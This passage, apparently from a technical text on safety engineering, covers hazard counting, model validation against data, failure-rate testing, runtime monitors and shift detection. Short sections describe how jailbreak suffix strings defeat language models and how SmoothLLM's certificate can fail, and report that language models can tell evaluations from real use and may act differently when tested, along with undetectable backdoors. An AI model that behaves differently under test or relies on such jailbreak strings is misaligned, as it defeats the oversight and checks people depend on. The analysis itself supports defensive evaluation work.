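Two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from the list. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 hazards, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all hazards, there are 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so about five are still missing. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, people with similar training tend to overlook the same things,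 which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The calculation also leaves out any hazard that neither team could have thought of.

### Estimating the share of failures nobody has seen

Records of past failures can support an estimate of how often the next one will be something new. Suppose an operator has recorded 40 failures and sorted them by cause, and six of them have causes that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is

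6/40 = 15%

I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It works because a record picked at random from the 40 has a 15% chance of being one of the six whose cause appears in none of the other 39. If the next failure arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it should have about the same chance of having a cause not yet recorded.

Forty records give only a rough estimate. If four other causes appear exactly twice, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be between almost zero and about a third. Even an estimate of zero would not be reassuring, because a cause responsible for 2% of failures has a 45% chance of not appearing in 40 records.

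The answer also depends on how finely someone sorts the failures. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found can illustrate this, although they are not a random sample of failures in use and so cannot predict the next one:

| Way of sorting the bugs | Bugs whose category appears only once | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By location: shim layer, tools or specification | 0 of 16 | 0% |
| By component | 3 of 16 | 19% |
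| By trigger, where the researchers list one | 5 of 14 | 36% |

All three calculations are correct, but each is for a different question. The next bug may well be in a familiar location but have a trigger nobody has seen. An operator should therefore choose categories before looking at the results, and make them fine enough that a failure in a known category would not need a new safeguard.

The estimate is invalid if the next failure does not come from the same process as the recorded ones. A software update, a new site or a change of season can introduce new causes of failure. An attacker can too, by choosing a condition because it has never occurred. The recorded failures must also be independent. If one storm makes 12 cameras fail, those 12 records contain little more information than one, but they raise the total and make the estimate too low.

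Repairs distort the count in the other direction. If engineers fix each cause as soon as it produces a failure, no cause can appear twice, and the estimate is 100% however few causes remain. Merging repeated reports of the same bug has the same effect. The record may also omit failures that nobody notices, such as a plausible but wrong answer from a classifier, so the 15% applies only to the kinds of failure that people detect and record.

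Even a valid estimate does not show what the new cause will be, how often failures will occur or how much harm the next failure will do. The estimate is usable only if the operator keeps every repeated failure in the record and starts a new count whenever the system or its surroundings change.

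## Testing assumptions before deployment

To test a listed assumption before the system goes into use, engineers first have to restate it as something they can measure. "The pump is fast enough" is too vague, but the stability proof for the water tank requires each lag to be below 1 second if the pump and the sensor have equal lags. To measure the pump's lag, engineers can command a sudden change and time how long the pump takes to cover 63% of it. They also have to choose the conditions for the test, because a pump may respond differently in cold water or after years of wear.

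Other assumptions from earlier examples become tests in the same way:

| Assumption | Quantity to measure | Limit the proof needs | Conditions to sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump and sensor are fast enough | The lag of each | Below 1 second | Cold and warm water, new and worn parts |
| Overall brightness stays inside the photograph's certified radius | Change in brightness from the original | One step out of 255 | Times of day, weather, different cameras |
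| The field can support predators | The largest number of prey it can hold | More than 8 | Wet and dry years |

A stopwatch is precise enough for a pump with a lag of about 0.1 seconds, but not one with a lag of 0.98 seconds, which is too close to the limit.

### Could the model have produced the data?

Some assumptions are harder to measure because the data mix two unknowns. For example, the small-gain condition requires an upper limit W on the model's relative error at each frequency, but an engineer who compares the pump's commands with its measured responses sees the model's error and the sensor's noise combined.

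Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, devised a test for this situation. Their model has a fixed part P and two unknown parts, a perturbation Δ that changes the dynamics and a noise signal w. The engineer scales both so that the largest allowed size is 1. An experiment then supplies a known input u and a measured output y, and the engineer asks whether any Δ and w satisfy

y = F(P, Δ)(w, u), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

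Here F(P, Δ) is the system that results from connecting Δ to P. The output has to match exactly, since w already includes measurement noise. The test has five steps:

1. Check that the model is stable for every allowed perturbation.
2. Run the experiment and split the recorded input and output into frequencies.
3. At each frequency, find the smallest noise that reproduces the data when combined with some allowed perturbation.
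4. Square these amounts and add them up over all frequencies.
5. If the total exceeds the noise limit, reject the model, because nothing inside the assumed sets could have produced the data.

The third step is an optimisation problem. An exact solution is easy to find when the model has only one or two separate perturbations. With more, a program may find only a lower limit on the noise, but that is enough to reject a model if the limit is too large.

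Suppose the tank's engineer assumes that the pump delivers the commanded flow with a relative error of at most W and a total noise of at most 0.15. The engineer sends it oscillating commands of strength 1 at three frequencies. The pump has a lag of 1 second that the engineer doesn't know about, and this run happens to contain no noise. At 1 radian per second, the response is 0.707 times as strong as the command and an eighth of a cycle late. Subtracting the command from the response leaves an oscillation of strength 0.707, which the assumed error and noise must account for.

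| Frequency (radians per second) | Discrepancy | Error allowed by W | Least noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.3 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.6 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.9 | 0 |

The minimum total noise is √(0.147² + 0.107²), or 0.182. This exceeds 0.15, so the model is inconsistent with the data. An engineer who tested only one of the three frequencies would have kept the false assumption, because each frequency passes on its own.

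The engineer can correct the model by raising W to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 at the three frequencies, which accounts for the whole discrepancy without any noise. The small-gain condition allows W to be as large as 1.03, 1.12 and 1.41 there, so the stability proof still holds if W also stays below the limit at every other frequency.

Raising the noise limit to 0.19 would also make the data fit, but it would be dangerous because an unmodelled lag can make a stable linear loop unstable, while added noise can't. Smith and Doyle note that the same data can often be attributed entirely to noise or entirely to perturbations, and that engineers in practice run many experiments to separate the two. Here, doubling the strength of the commands would separate them. The discrepancy from the lag also doubles, and the least total noise needed to fit the data rises to 0.36, which refutes the version with a limit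 of 0.19.

### Refuted, or not yet refuted

Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term because an experiment can only invalidate a model. If the data pass, some perturbation and noise allowed by the model could have produced them, but the actual perturbation and noise may have been different. With the larger W, for instance, the pump's responses fit both a 1-second lag without noise and a smaller error with a little noise. The next experiment may still refute the model. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, say that such data "corroborate" the model, which they stress is a weaker statement than invalidation.

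A model can also pass when it shouldn't. Because the test treats each frequency separately, the perturbation it finds may respond to an input that hasn't arrived yet, which no physical component can do. Smith and Dullerud describe a test in time that excludes this. It applies to a linear perturbation that can change over time but never amplifies a signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). At every moment, the total energy that has come out must be no more than the total that has gone in. Suppose the input is 1 and then 3, and the output is 2 and then 1. By the end, 10 units of energy have gone in and 5 have come out, which meets the condition. But after the first moment, only 1 unit had gone in and 4 had come out, so no such perturbation could have produced this output.

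Time-domain tests can become NP-hard when several perturbations interact. Smith and Dullerud therefore propose conditions that a computer can check more easily. A model that meets these conditions is refuted, but some bad models may not meet them.

The method's great strength is that it assumes nothing about the physical system. All the assumptions are in the model, and the method checks whether the data contradict them. However, Smith and Doyle admit that their particular assumptions, such as noise of limited total energy, severely restrict the experiments an engineer can use.

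In *Model Validation for Robust Control and Controller Validation*, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2000) use data to construct a set of models that contains the true system with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than testing a set that someone has proposed. The engineer can then state in a proof how likely the set is to contain the system. The method assumes that a true linear system exists, that it doesn't change over time, and that the noise has stable statistics. The set also depends heavily on the experiment. Two experiments on the same equipment give different sets, each with a 95% probability of containing the system, and one may be much more useful for proving stability. Gevers and colleagues recommend designing the experiment with the controller in mind, so that the remaining uncertainty interferes with the proof as little as possible.

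### Water tanks at Caltech

In his doctoral thesis, *Model Validation for Uncertain Systems*, Smith (1990) applied the refutation test to a laboratory process control experiment. He used the example to show the limits of uncertain models in describing a physical system.

A Caltech rig from the same period shows where the numbers in such a model come from. According to MathWorks' *Control of a Two Tank System*, a software demonstration based on the rig, computer-controlled valves feed hot and cold water into an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and the controller has to keep each tank at its target temperature. In *The Two Tank Experiment*, Smith and Doyle (1988) presented the rig as a source of benchmark problems and compared a model derived from physics with early measurements.

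Experiments showed that the linear model of the upper tank's temperature works only for slow changes, because it leaves out the time water takes to mix. When the temperature oscillates about once every 50 seconds, the real response lags the model's by half a cycle, a delay like the one that destabilised Rohrs's adaptive controller.

MathWorks uses these observations to set a limit on the relative error that rises with frequency. The formula allows an error in the upper temperature of about 14% for one oscillation every 1,000 seconds and 189% for one every 50 seconds. When the allowed error exceeds 100%, even the direction of the response is uncertain. The noise allowance is 3% of the difference between the hot and cold supply temperatures.

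In the demonstration, a controller designed without these limits performed much worse in the worst case they allow, and one designed with them was more robust. But MathWorks describes the limits as rough, and the demonstration uses them without putting them through the refutation test. Any errors in the limits would carry over into a proof based on them.

Engineers have used related methods on aircraft. In *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models Using Flight Test Data*, Dorobantu, Seiler and Balas tested an uncertain simulation model against flight data from a University of Minnesota drone. They showed that for simple linear systems, a statistical validation test is equivalent to a standard robustness calculation. They then used random simulations to extend the approach to a nonlinear aircraft model.

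### How many trials a failure rate needs

Some assumptions concern how often something happens, for example that a camera takes fewer than 1 in 1,000 photographs outside the perturbation set. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

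(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is just below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

The 95% refers to the test, not the particular system. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A company that tests twenty such systems should expect one to pass.

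The same calculation works for hours of operation. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to support such a rate by testing alone. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, but any change to the software during that time would mean starting again.

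Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible ways around the problem. One is to predict future reliability from how quickly engineers find and fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli concluded that this also takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will not fail together.

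Suppose two versions each run for 100,000 hours without failing. The upper bound on each version's failure rate is then 3 in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours, as required. But if only 1% of each version's failures also affect the other, the rate of joint failures could be 300 times the limit. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates, because joint failures are as rare as the failures the engineers wanted to rule out.

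The strongest argument for formal analysis is that a proof can support claims that no practical amount of testing could, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. For example, the Lyapunov proof for the tank covers every starting level and every single lag without any trials.

The argument is much weaker when the required rate is modest. For instance, a few thousand images are enough to measure an ImageNet classifier's error rate accurately. The argument also doesn't help if an assumption is itself about a very rare event. If the proof assumes that the pump never sticks, engineers who know nothing else about the pump would need 3 billion hours of pumping to show that it sticks less than once in a billion hours.

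Testers can learn more from each trial if they record how close it came to the limit. Suppose 50 pumps have an average lag of 0.1 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the limit is 1 second. If the testers record only that all 50 passed, they can conclude that fewer than about 6% of pumps exceed the limit. But the limit is 45 standard deviations above the average, so if the lags follow a bell curve, far fewer than one in a billion pumps exceed it.

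How much smaller the share is depends on whether lags still follow a bell curve that far from the average, and 50 pumps are too few to confirm that. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the same average and standard deviation guarantee only that fewer than about 1 pump in 2,000 exceeds the limit, even if both figures are exactly right. A claim of one in a billion therefore needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how a pump's motor and pipes limit its lag.

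### An assumption about a language model

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed *SmoothLLM*, a defence whose certificate depends on a testable assumption. It protects language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks include a string of characters found by an automated search. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. If the jailbreak fails on most copies, SmoothLLM returns the response from one of the copies on which it failed.

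The certificate assumes that the string is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least k of the string's characters have changed. Robey and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments rather than deriving it from the model's weights. In the experiments, jailbreaks succeeded much less often as more characters changed. But a steep fall in the success rate doesn't establish k-instability, which requires the rate to reach zero.

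*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that the assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces it with a weaker one, which allows the jailbreak to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. The paper then uses measured attack success rates to calculate a lower limit on the probability that the defence works.

A small example shows how much ε matters. Suppose SmoothLLM makes 11 copies, and each has a 90% chance of receiving at least k changes in the string. In the worst case, the jailbreak works on every copy with fewer changes. The chance that it fails on a given copy is then 0.9 × (1 − ε), and the defence works if it fails on at least six:

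| Success rate after k or more changes (ε) | Guaranteed chance that the defence works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 94.2% |
| 40% | 60.7% |

The vote can tolerate a small violation of the original assumption but not a large one, so ε is worth measuring. A tester can make many copies of a jailbreak string, change at least k characters at random in each, and count how often the jailbreak still works. If it fails on all of 300 altered copies, the 3/n rule supports an ε below 1% for that string and that model.

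Averaging ε over many strings can be misleading. Suppose 80% of strings always fail after k changes and 20% always succeed. The average ε is 20%, for which the table gives 94.2%. But the defence fails every time against that 20%, so it works against only about 80% of strings. An attacker who finds one string that always succeeds can reuse it. The calculation needs an ε that holds for each string separately, which is much harder to establish than an average.

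The assumption is also less plausible for jailbreaks in ordinary language, which often remain readable after several typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra include such attacks in their framework, but a measured ε describes only the attacks in the sample.

### What the tests assume

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a camera system passes 3,000 trials, but only 30 of them took place at night. The upper bound on its failure rate at night is then about 10%. If half the images in service are taken at night, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5%, although the test seemed to support a rate below 0.1%. Testers can avoid this by matching the trials to expected use or by setting a separate target for each important condition, but both approaches require them to know which conditions matter.

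The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 short drives, and all the images from a drive succeed or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent trials.

A test result applies to a deployed system only if the system is the same version that was tested, with the same weights and the same rounding. If engineers fix a bug after 2,900 successful trials, they have to restart the 3/n calculation unless they can show that the earlier results still hold, even if they have good reason to think the new version is better. The same applies when a supplier updates the system.

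Finally, the system has to behave the same way under test as in use. Engineers can usually assume this of a pump, but software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Language models can tell tests from real use without being programmed to do so. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people.

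A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, more trials of the same kind won't help, because 3,000 successes in recognisable tests support a low failure rate only in such tests. Testers can make trials more realistic, for instance by building them from records of actual use. But if the model mistakes only a tenth of the trials for real use, the tester has 300 relevant trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

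## Checking assumptions while the system runs

An assumption that passed every test before release can become false later. A hospital may replace an imaging scanner, a camera lens may degrade, or people may start asking a language model different questions. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives these examples and notes that the correct answers usually arrive late or never, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. The software can change too. A library update may add numbers in a different order, and a supplier may replace the model.

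Software changes are the easiest to detect if the operator has the files. A program can compute a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the weights or the code, and compare it with the checksum of the tested version. Customers of a hosted model can't do this and have to rely on the provider to announce updates. Checksums also can't detect changes in the system's surroundings, so engineers add an assumption monitor, a component that estimates during operation whether an assumption still holds.

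### Monitors derived from the proof

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe a way to turn a verified model into a monitor. Their example is a water tank in which the flow responds instantly and the danger is overflow. The tank contains x litres and can hold m. At least once every ε seconds, the controller reads the level and chooses a net inflow f, in litres per second, between −1 and (m − x)/ε. Even at the highest permitted inflow, the tank is at most full when the controller next acts, so they can prove that the level stays between 0 and m.

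The monitor's input is a pair of successive readings. If x is the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, t⁺ the time between them and f⁺ the chosen flow, the monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

For each pair of readings, the monitor outputs yes or no. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank started at a safe level and every pair of readings has passed, the level is safe at the latest reading. A theorem prover derives the monitor's formula by trying to prove that the model can get from any earlier state to any later one. This is false in general, so some conditions remain unproved, and these become the formula. If the readings satisfy them, the proof is complete for that run of the system.

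The method produces monitors for three points in the control cycle. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, contains 99, and has a controller that acts every 2 seconds:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. The highest permitted inflow is 0.5. If the software asks for 0.8, the level could reach 100.6 before the next decision, so the monitor substitutes a command that the proof covers, such as no inflow.
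- The prediction monitor also acts before the command takes effect, but it allows for a limited error in the model. If the real flow can differ from the command by 0.1, an inflow of 0.5 could bring the level to 100.2, so this monitor permits only 0.4.
- The model monitor checks what happened. After 2 seconds at 0.4, the level should be 99.8. A reading of 99.9 means that the tank is not behaving like the model, although it has not overflowed.

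A monitor that only checks whether the water level exceeds 100 litres would be simpler, but it would detect the problem after water had already spilled. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a program can often stop and handle an error, but nobody can undo a physical event and try something else. A car that must stay a foot away from other cars therefore needs a monitor that compares the gap with the stopping distance at its current speed.

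The exact equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is too strict for real equipment, because clocks drift and sensors are noisy. Engineers therefore include tolerances in the model and prove that it is still safe. If the tolerances are too narrow, the monitor keeps triggering the fallback unnecessarily. The guarantee also needs a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model between readings. Without one, the monitor can still detect deviations when it takes a reading, but the fallback may start too late.

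The monitor detects some sensor faults but misses others. If the sensor is stuck at 60 litres while water flows in, the reading doesn't rise as predicted, and the monitor detects the fault. If the sensor always reads 2 litres too low, both readings in each pair are wrong by the same amount, so the equation still balances and the tank overflows without an alarm. The 2018 paper extends the method to sensors with a known maximum error. If that maximum is 2 litres, the controller could stop filling at a reading of 98, but someone has to establish the maximum first.

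The monitor is itself a program, so it has an implementation gap. ModelPlex evaluates the formula with ranges instead of single rounded numbers, so rounding can cause extra alarms but can't hide a violation. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) went further by generating verified executables for the controller and its monitors, which they tried on ordinary robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings behave like the model, and the monitors check this during operation.

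### Confidence in each assumption

Often the measurements don't settle whether an assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore estimate probabilities. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula that guarantees safety, such as "A₁ and A₂".
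2. Build a monitor for each assumption. Its input is the observations so far, and its output is the estimated probability that the assumption holds. Then calibrate it on recorded data. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption holds 90% of the time, and likewise for every other output.
3. Combine the outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies.

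Suppose the monitors output 0.95 for A₁ and 0.90 for A₂, and the proof needs both assumptions to hold. If the assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. Otherwise it depends on how the failures overlap. If A₁ and A₂ never fail together, their failure probabilities of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, and the confidence is 0.85. If A₁ fails only when A₂ does, the confidence is 0.90.

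With two assumptions, the error from assuming independence is small here, but it can grow with the number of assumptions. For ten assumptions with a confidence of 0.95 each, multiplying gives 0.60, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. Independence also matters more for redundant equipment, as it did for programs written by separate teams. If the system is safe as long as either of two sensors works, with the same confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, assuming independence gives 0.995. That figure drops to 0.95 if the better sensor fails only when the other does.

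Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined confidence is close to the true chance of safety under certain conditions. The average error is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the chance that the system stays safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't allow,
- the chance that it stays safe when it fits the model but violates the assumptions,
- the combined monitor's average error about whether the assumptions hold.

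The first two matter because if a system usually stays safe when an assumption fails, low confidence in its assumptions is a false warning. They are unnecessary if the engineer only wants to limit overconfidence, since the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold.

Limiting the third quantity requires further conditions. The researchers' bounds cover two assumptions, which must be independent once the combined confidence is known. Each monitor must also contain all the relevant information about its own assumption. For the product, the researchers also assume that knowing the combined confidence doesn't make the individual outputs more variable.

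They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a neural network drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly, so it has to gather speed on the opposite slope. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption covers its starting position and sensor errors, and the other requires it to move as the verified model predicts, on the gentler of two possible hills. The data came from 2,002 runs. In the second simulation, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in about a third of the 194 runs a fin gets stuck. The assumptions concern the vehicle's position and heading, and whether its motion fits the model.

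The table compares each monitor's output with whether the system stayed safe. The ranking score is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Confidence used | Car: average error | Car: ranking score | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
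| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

Multiplying the two monitors' outputs worked better than monitoring either assumption alone. Logistic regression, which learns how to combine the outputs, did best on the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together. Broken assumptions were a good sign of danger. When assumptions were broken, the car stayed safe in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%.

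The measured results are more convincing than the theorem's guarantee. For the product, the theorem's bound on the average error is at least the sum of the two monitors' largest calibration errors. For the car, those were 0.157 and 0.322, so the bound is about 0.5, while the measured average error was only 0.087.

The monitors' confidence was least trustworthy when it was high. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence, which worked for the underwater vehicle. For the car, the product's largest overestimate stayed at about 0.18. This was because the second monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more, the range in which an operator is most likely to rely on it. They suggest using such confidences as an early warning instead of a final verdict on safety.

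Calibration also depends on data that resemble later use. A monitor calibrated with stuck fins may output misleading probabilities when seaweed slows the propeller.

### How many alarms are right

To act on a confidence, someone has to choose a level that triggers an alarm. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 hour out of 10,000. The monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those hours and in 1% of the others. A million hours of operation then look like this:

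| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption false (100 hours) | 99 | 1 |
| Assumption true (999,900 hours) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are right, or about 1%. An operator gets an alarm roughly every 100 hours, nearly always a false one, and may start to ignore them. The absence of an alarm is still informative, because it lowers the chance that the assumption is false from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million.

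For half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. They could instead act only when a second monitor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, which would make about half the alarms correct too. This works only if the two monitors' errors are independent, so two programs that use the same dirty camera would not be enough. False alarms matter less when the response disrupts little. Slowing a delivery robot for ten seconds every 100 hours is a minor loss, but an emergency landing that often would be a serious one.

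### Statistical tests for changed data

Repeated checking also creates false alarms. If a test has a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour and the hours are independent, it will almost certainly raise one within 1,000 hours. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the overall chance of a false alarm, however long they run.

The test takes a score for each new item, such as how uncertain a classifier is about an image. It ranks the score against a fixed set of reference scores to get a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, p averages one half. The test places imaginary bets that p will be higher or lower than one half. It starts with a wealth of 1, and in the simplest version the largest bet on a high p multiplies the wealth by 2p.

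If nothing has changed, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and by Ville's inequality there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. If a damaged lens makes the images harder to classify, every new score might have a rank of 0.9. Each image would then multiply the wealth by 1.8, and the wealth would pass 20 after six images, triggering an alarm.

The reference set is only a sample, so the ranks can be slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues use a method that subtracts an amount from each bet's gain to allow for this error. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the subtraction cancels any gain from an average rank within about 0.043 of 0.5. A change that moves the average from 0.50 to 0.54 may therefore never raise an alarm. With 100,000 reference scores, this margin falls to about 0.004. If the engineer also allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the ranks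 are within that error, the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

Older versions of the test compare each new score with all earlier ones, so after a change, the changed data join the comparison and start to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also avoids this problem by using a fixed reference set. Its method calculates the exact distribution of each new rank from the ranks before it, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit.

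A late change is harder to detect because bets placed before it tend to lose wealth. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, an earlier method typically detected an immediate change after 24 observations, but needed 216 if the change came after 4,000 normal ones. Their own method divides the starting wealth among many bettors that start at different times, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing.

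The test of the new method used photographs to which other researchers had added noise, blur and similar corruptions. With 1,000 reference images, and with the corruption starting after 8,000 clean images, the new method had a median detection delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The new method detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, and the earlier one detected none in that time. These were the most severe corruptions in the collection, so milder ones would probably take longer to detect.

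Liu and colleagues prove that if a test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow with the time before the change, though it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of that time. Traditional tests control only the average time between false alarms, so their delay need not grow, but they will eventually raise a false alarm.

The test can detect only changes that affect the score, so it can miss important ones even when its false alarms are limited. For example, a classifier can be confidently wrong about a new kind of image, in which case its uncertainty stays normal. Because the bets concern the average rank, a fault that makes half the images unusually easy and half unusually hard may also go undetected. Each item can at most double the wealth, so a test that starts at 1 needs at least five items to reach 20 and can't be relied on to stop a single malicious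 prompt to a language model.

The false-alarm guarantee itself assumes that the scores are independent as long as nothing has changed, but scores from successive video frames are not independent. A car that drives through a long tunnel produces hundreds of similar scores in a row, which can trigger an alarm even if the reference data included the right share of tunnels. Updating the classifier can also trigger an alarm because the same images then get different scores, so engineers should collect new reference scores after every update.

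A real change in the data may also be harmless. If a pump's typical lag rises from 0.10 to 0.15 seconds, a test may raise an alarm even though the stability proof holds for any lag below 1 second. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore describes a monitor that tracks the deployed model's average risk and raises an alarm only when performance falls too far below normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also distinguishes harmful from harmless changes, for decision systems whose outcomes become known late, because harmless changes should not trigger costly interventions. *WATCH* (2025) weights the data so that the test accounts for some shifts. These tests suit a claim about accuracy. To check an assumption in a proof, it is better to compare the quantity directly with the limit in the proof,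 if the system can measure it.

### Time to act and a safe fallback

A delay of 51 images lasts about two and a half days for a scanner that takes 20 images a day. For a car camera that takes ten images a second, it lasts about 5 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 70 metres. Whether the delay is short enough depends on how soon the changed conditions can cause harm and how long the response takes.

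In the earlier tank example, lags of 1.5 seconds in both the pump and the sensor make the swings in the water level double about every 12 seconds. If the swings start at 1 centimetre and the tank overflows when they reach 16 centimetres, there are about 48 seconds to detect the problem and respond. Reducing the feedback gain from 2 to 0.5 would be a suitable fallback, because the loop then tolerates lags of up to 4 seconds each. An automatic switch could do this in time, but an operator who has to walk to the control room might not.

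Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove two theorems about fallback control. One shows that a suitable fallback keeps the system safe if a monitor rejects a command before it takes effect. The other covers physical motion that violates the model, and it requires the fallback to start from the last state before the violation. A real system can't return to that state, so engineers have to leave enough room for the deviation beforehand, as they do with the prediction monitor.

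Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't just stop as a delivery robot usually can. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, notes that current safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, for example when an autopilot fails. This doesn't suit machines that must handle emergencies without an orderly handover to a person.

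Software agents have the same problem when their actions are hard to undo. Stopping an agent after it has sent a confidential message doesn't bring the message back. Rueß gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that quickly became abusive on a social network. Its operators took it offline, which stopped new posts but didn't undo the earlier ones. A program can hold an agent's command to delete files until a monitor has checked it, much as the controller monitor holds a command to a valve.

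### Conditions that the monitor can't measure

The quantities that determine whether an assumption holds may be impossible to measure while the system runs. A taxiing plane that estimates its position with a neural network may have no other measurement of that position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived a monitor that uses only the network's estimates. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the network behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and the attack may be the first measurable sign of it.

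Sometimes engineers can add a measurement. A second level sensor of a different type would probably expose the one that reads 2 litres too low. A satellite receiver could provide an independent check on the plane's position, though the check would be only as precise as the receiver.

Monitors can detect some conditions that nobody listed. If a crosswind pushes the taxiing plane into another strip, a model monitor with access to the true position would register a movement that the model doesn't allow, even if no engineer had thought of wind. Ruchkin and colleagues similarly argue that their method has the advantage of not requiring a complete list of hazards. This advantage extends only to conditions that affect the measured quantities, and their guarantee also requires the monitors to be well calibrated for those conditions.

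A condition can also cause harm without violating the model. Suppose the tank's outlet pipe breaks just beyond the valve. Water floods the room but still leaves the tank at the commanded rate. Every reading satisfies the monitor's formula, because the proof defined safety only as a water level between 0 and m.

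## How much testing a proof can replace

A proof and a set of tests can both lower the chance that a system fails. Simple arithmetic shows how much of that chance a proof can remove:

P(failure) ≤ P(some assumption is false) + P(failure when every assumption is true)

A correct proof rules out failure when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't change the chance that an assumption is false. Suppose a correct proof uses four assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is between 1% and 4%, depending on how they overlap. An engineer who doesn't know the overlap can promise only that the chance of failure is at most 4%.

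The proof may also contain a mistake, or the program that checked it may have a bug, as Lean's did in 2026. If the chance of this is 0.1%, the bound rises to 4.1%. A better proof barely lowers it, while testing the assumptions lowers it a lot:

| Improvement | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Cut the chance of a faulty proof from 0.1% to one in a million | 4.0% |
| Test two assumptions until each has only a 0.1% chance of being false | 2.3% |
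| Test all four assumptions to that level | 0.5% |

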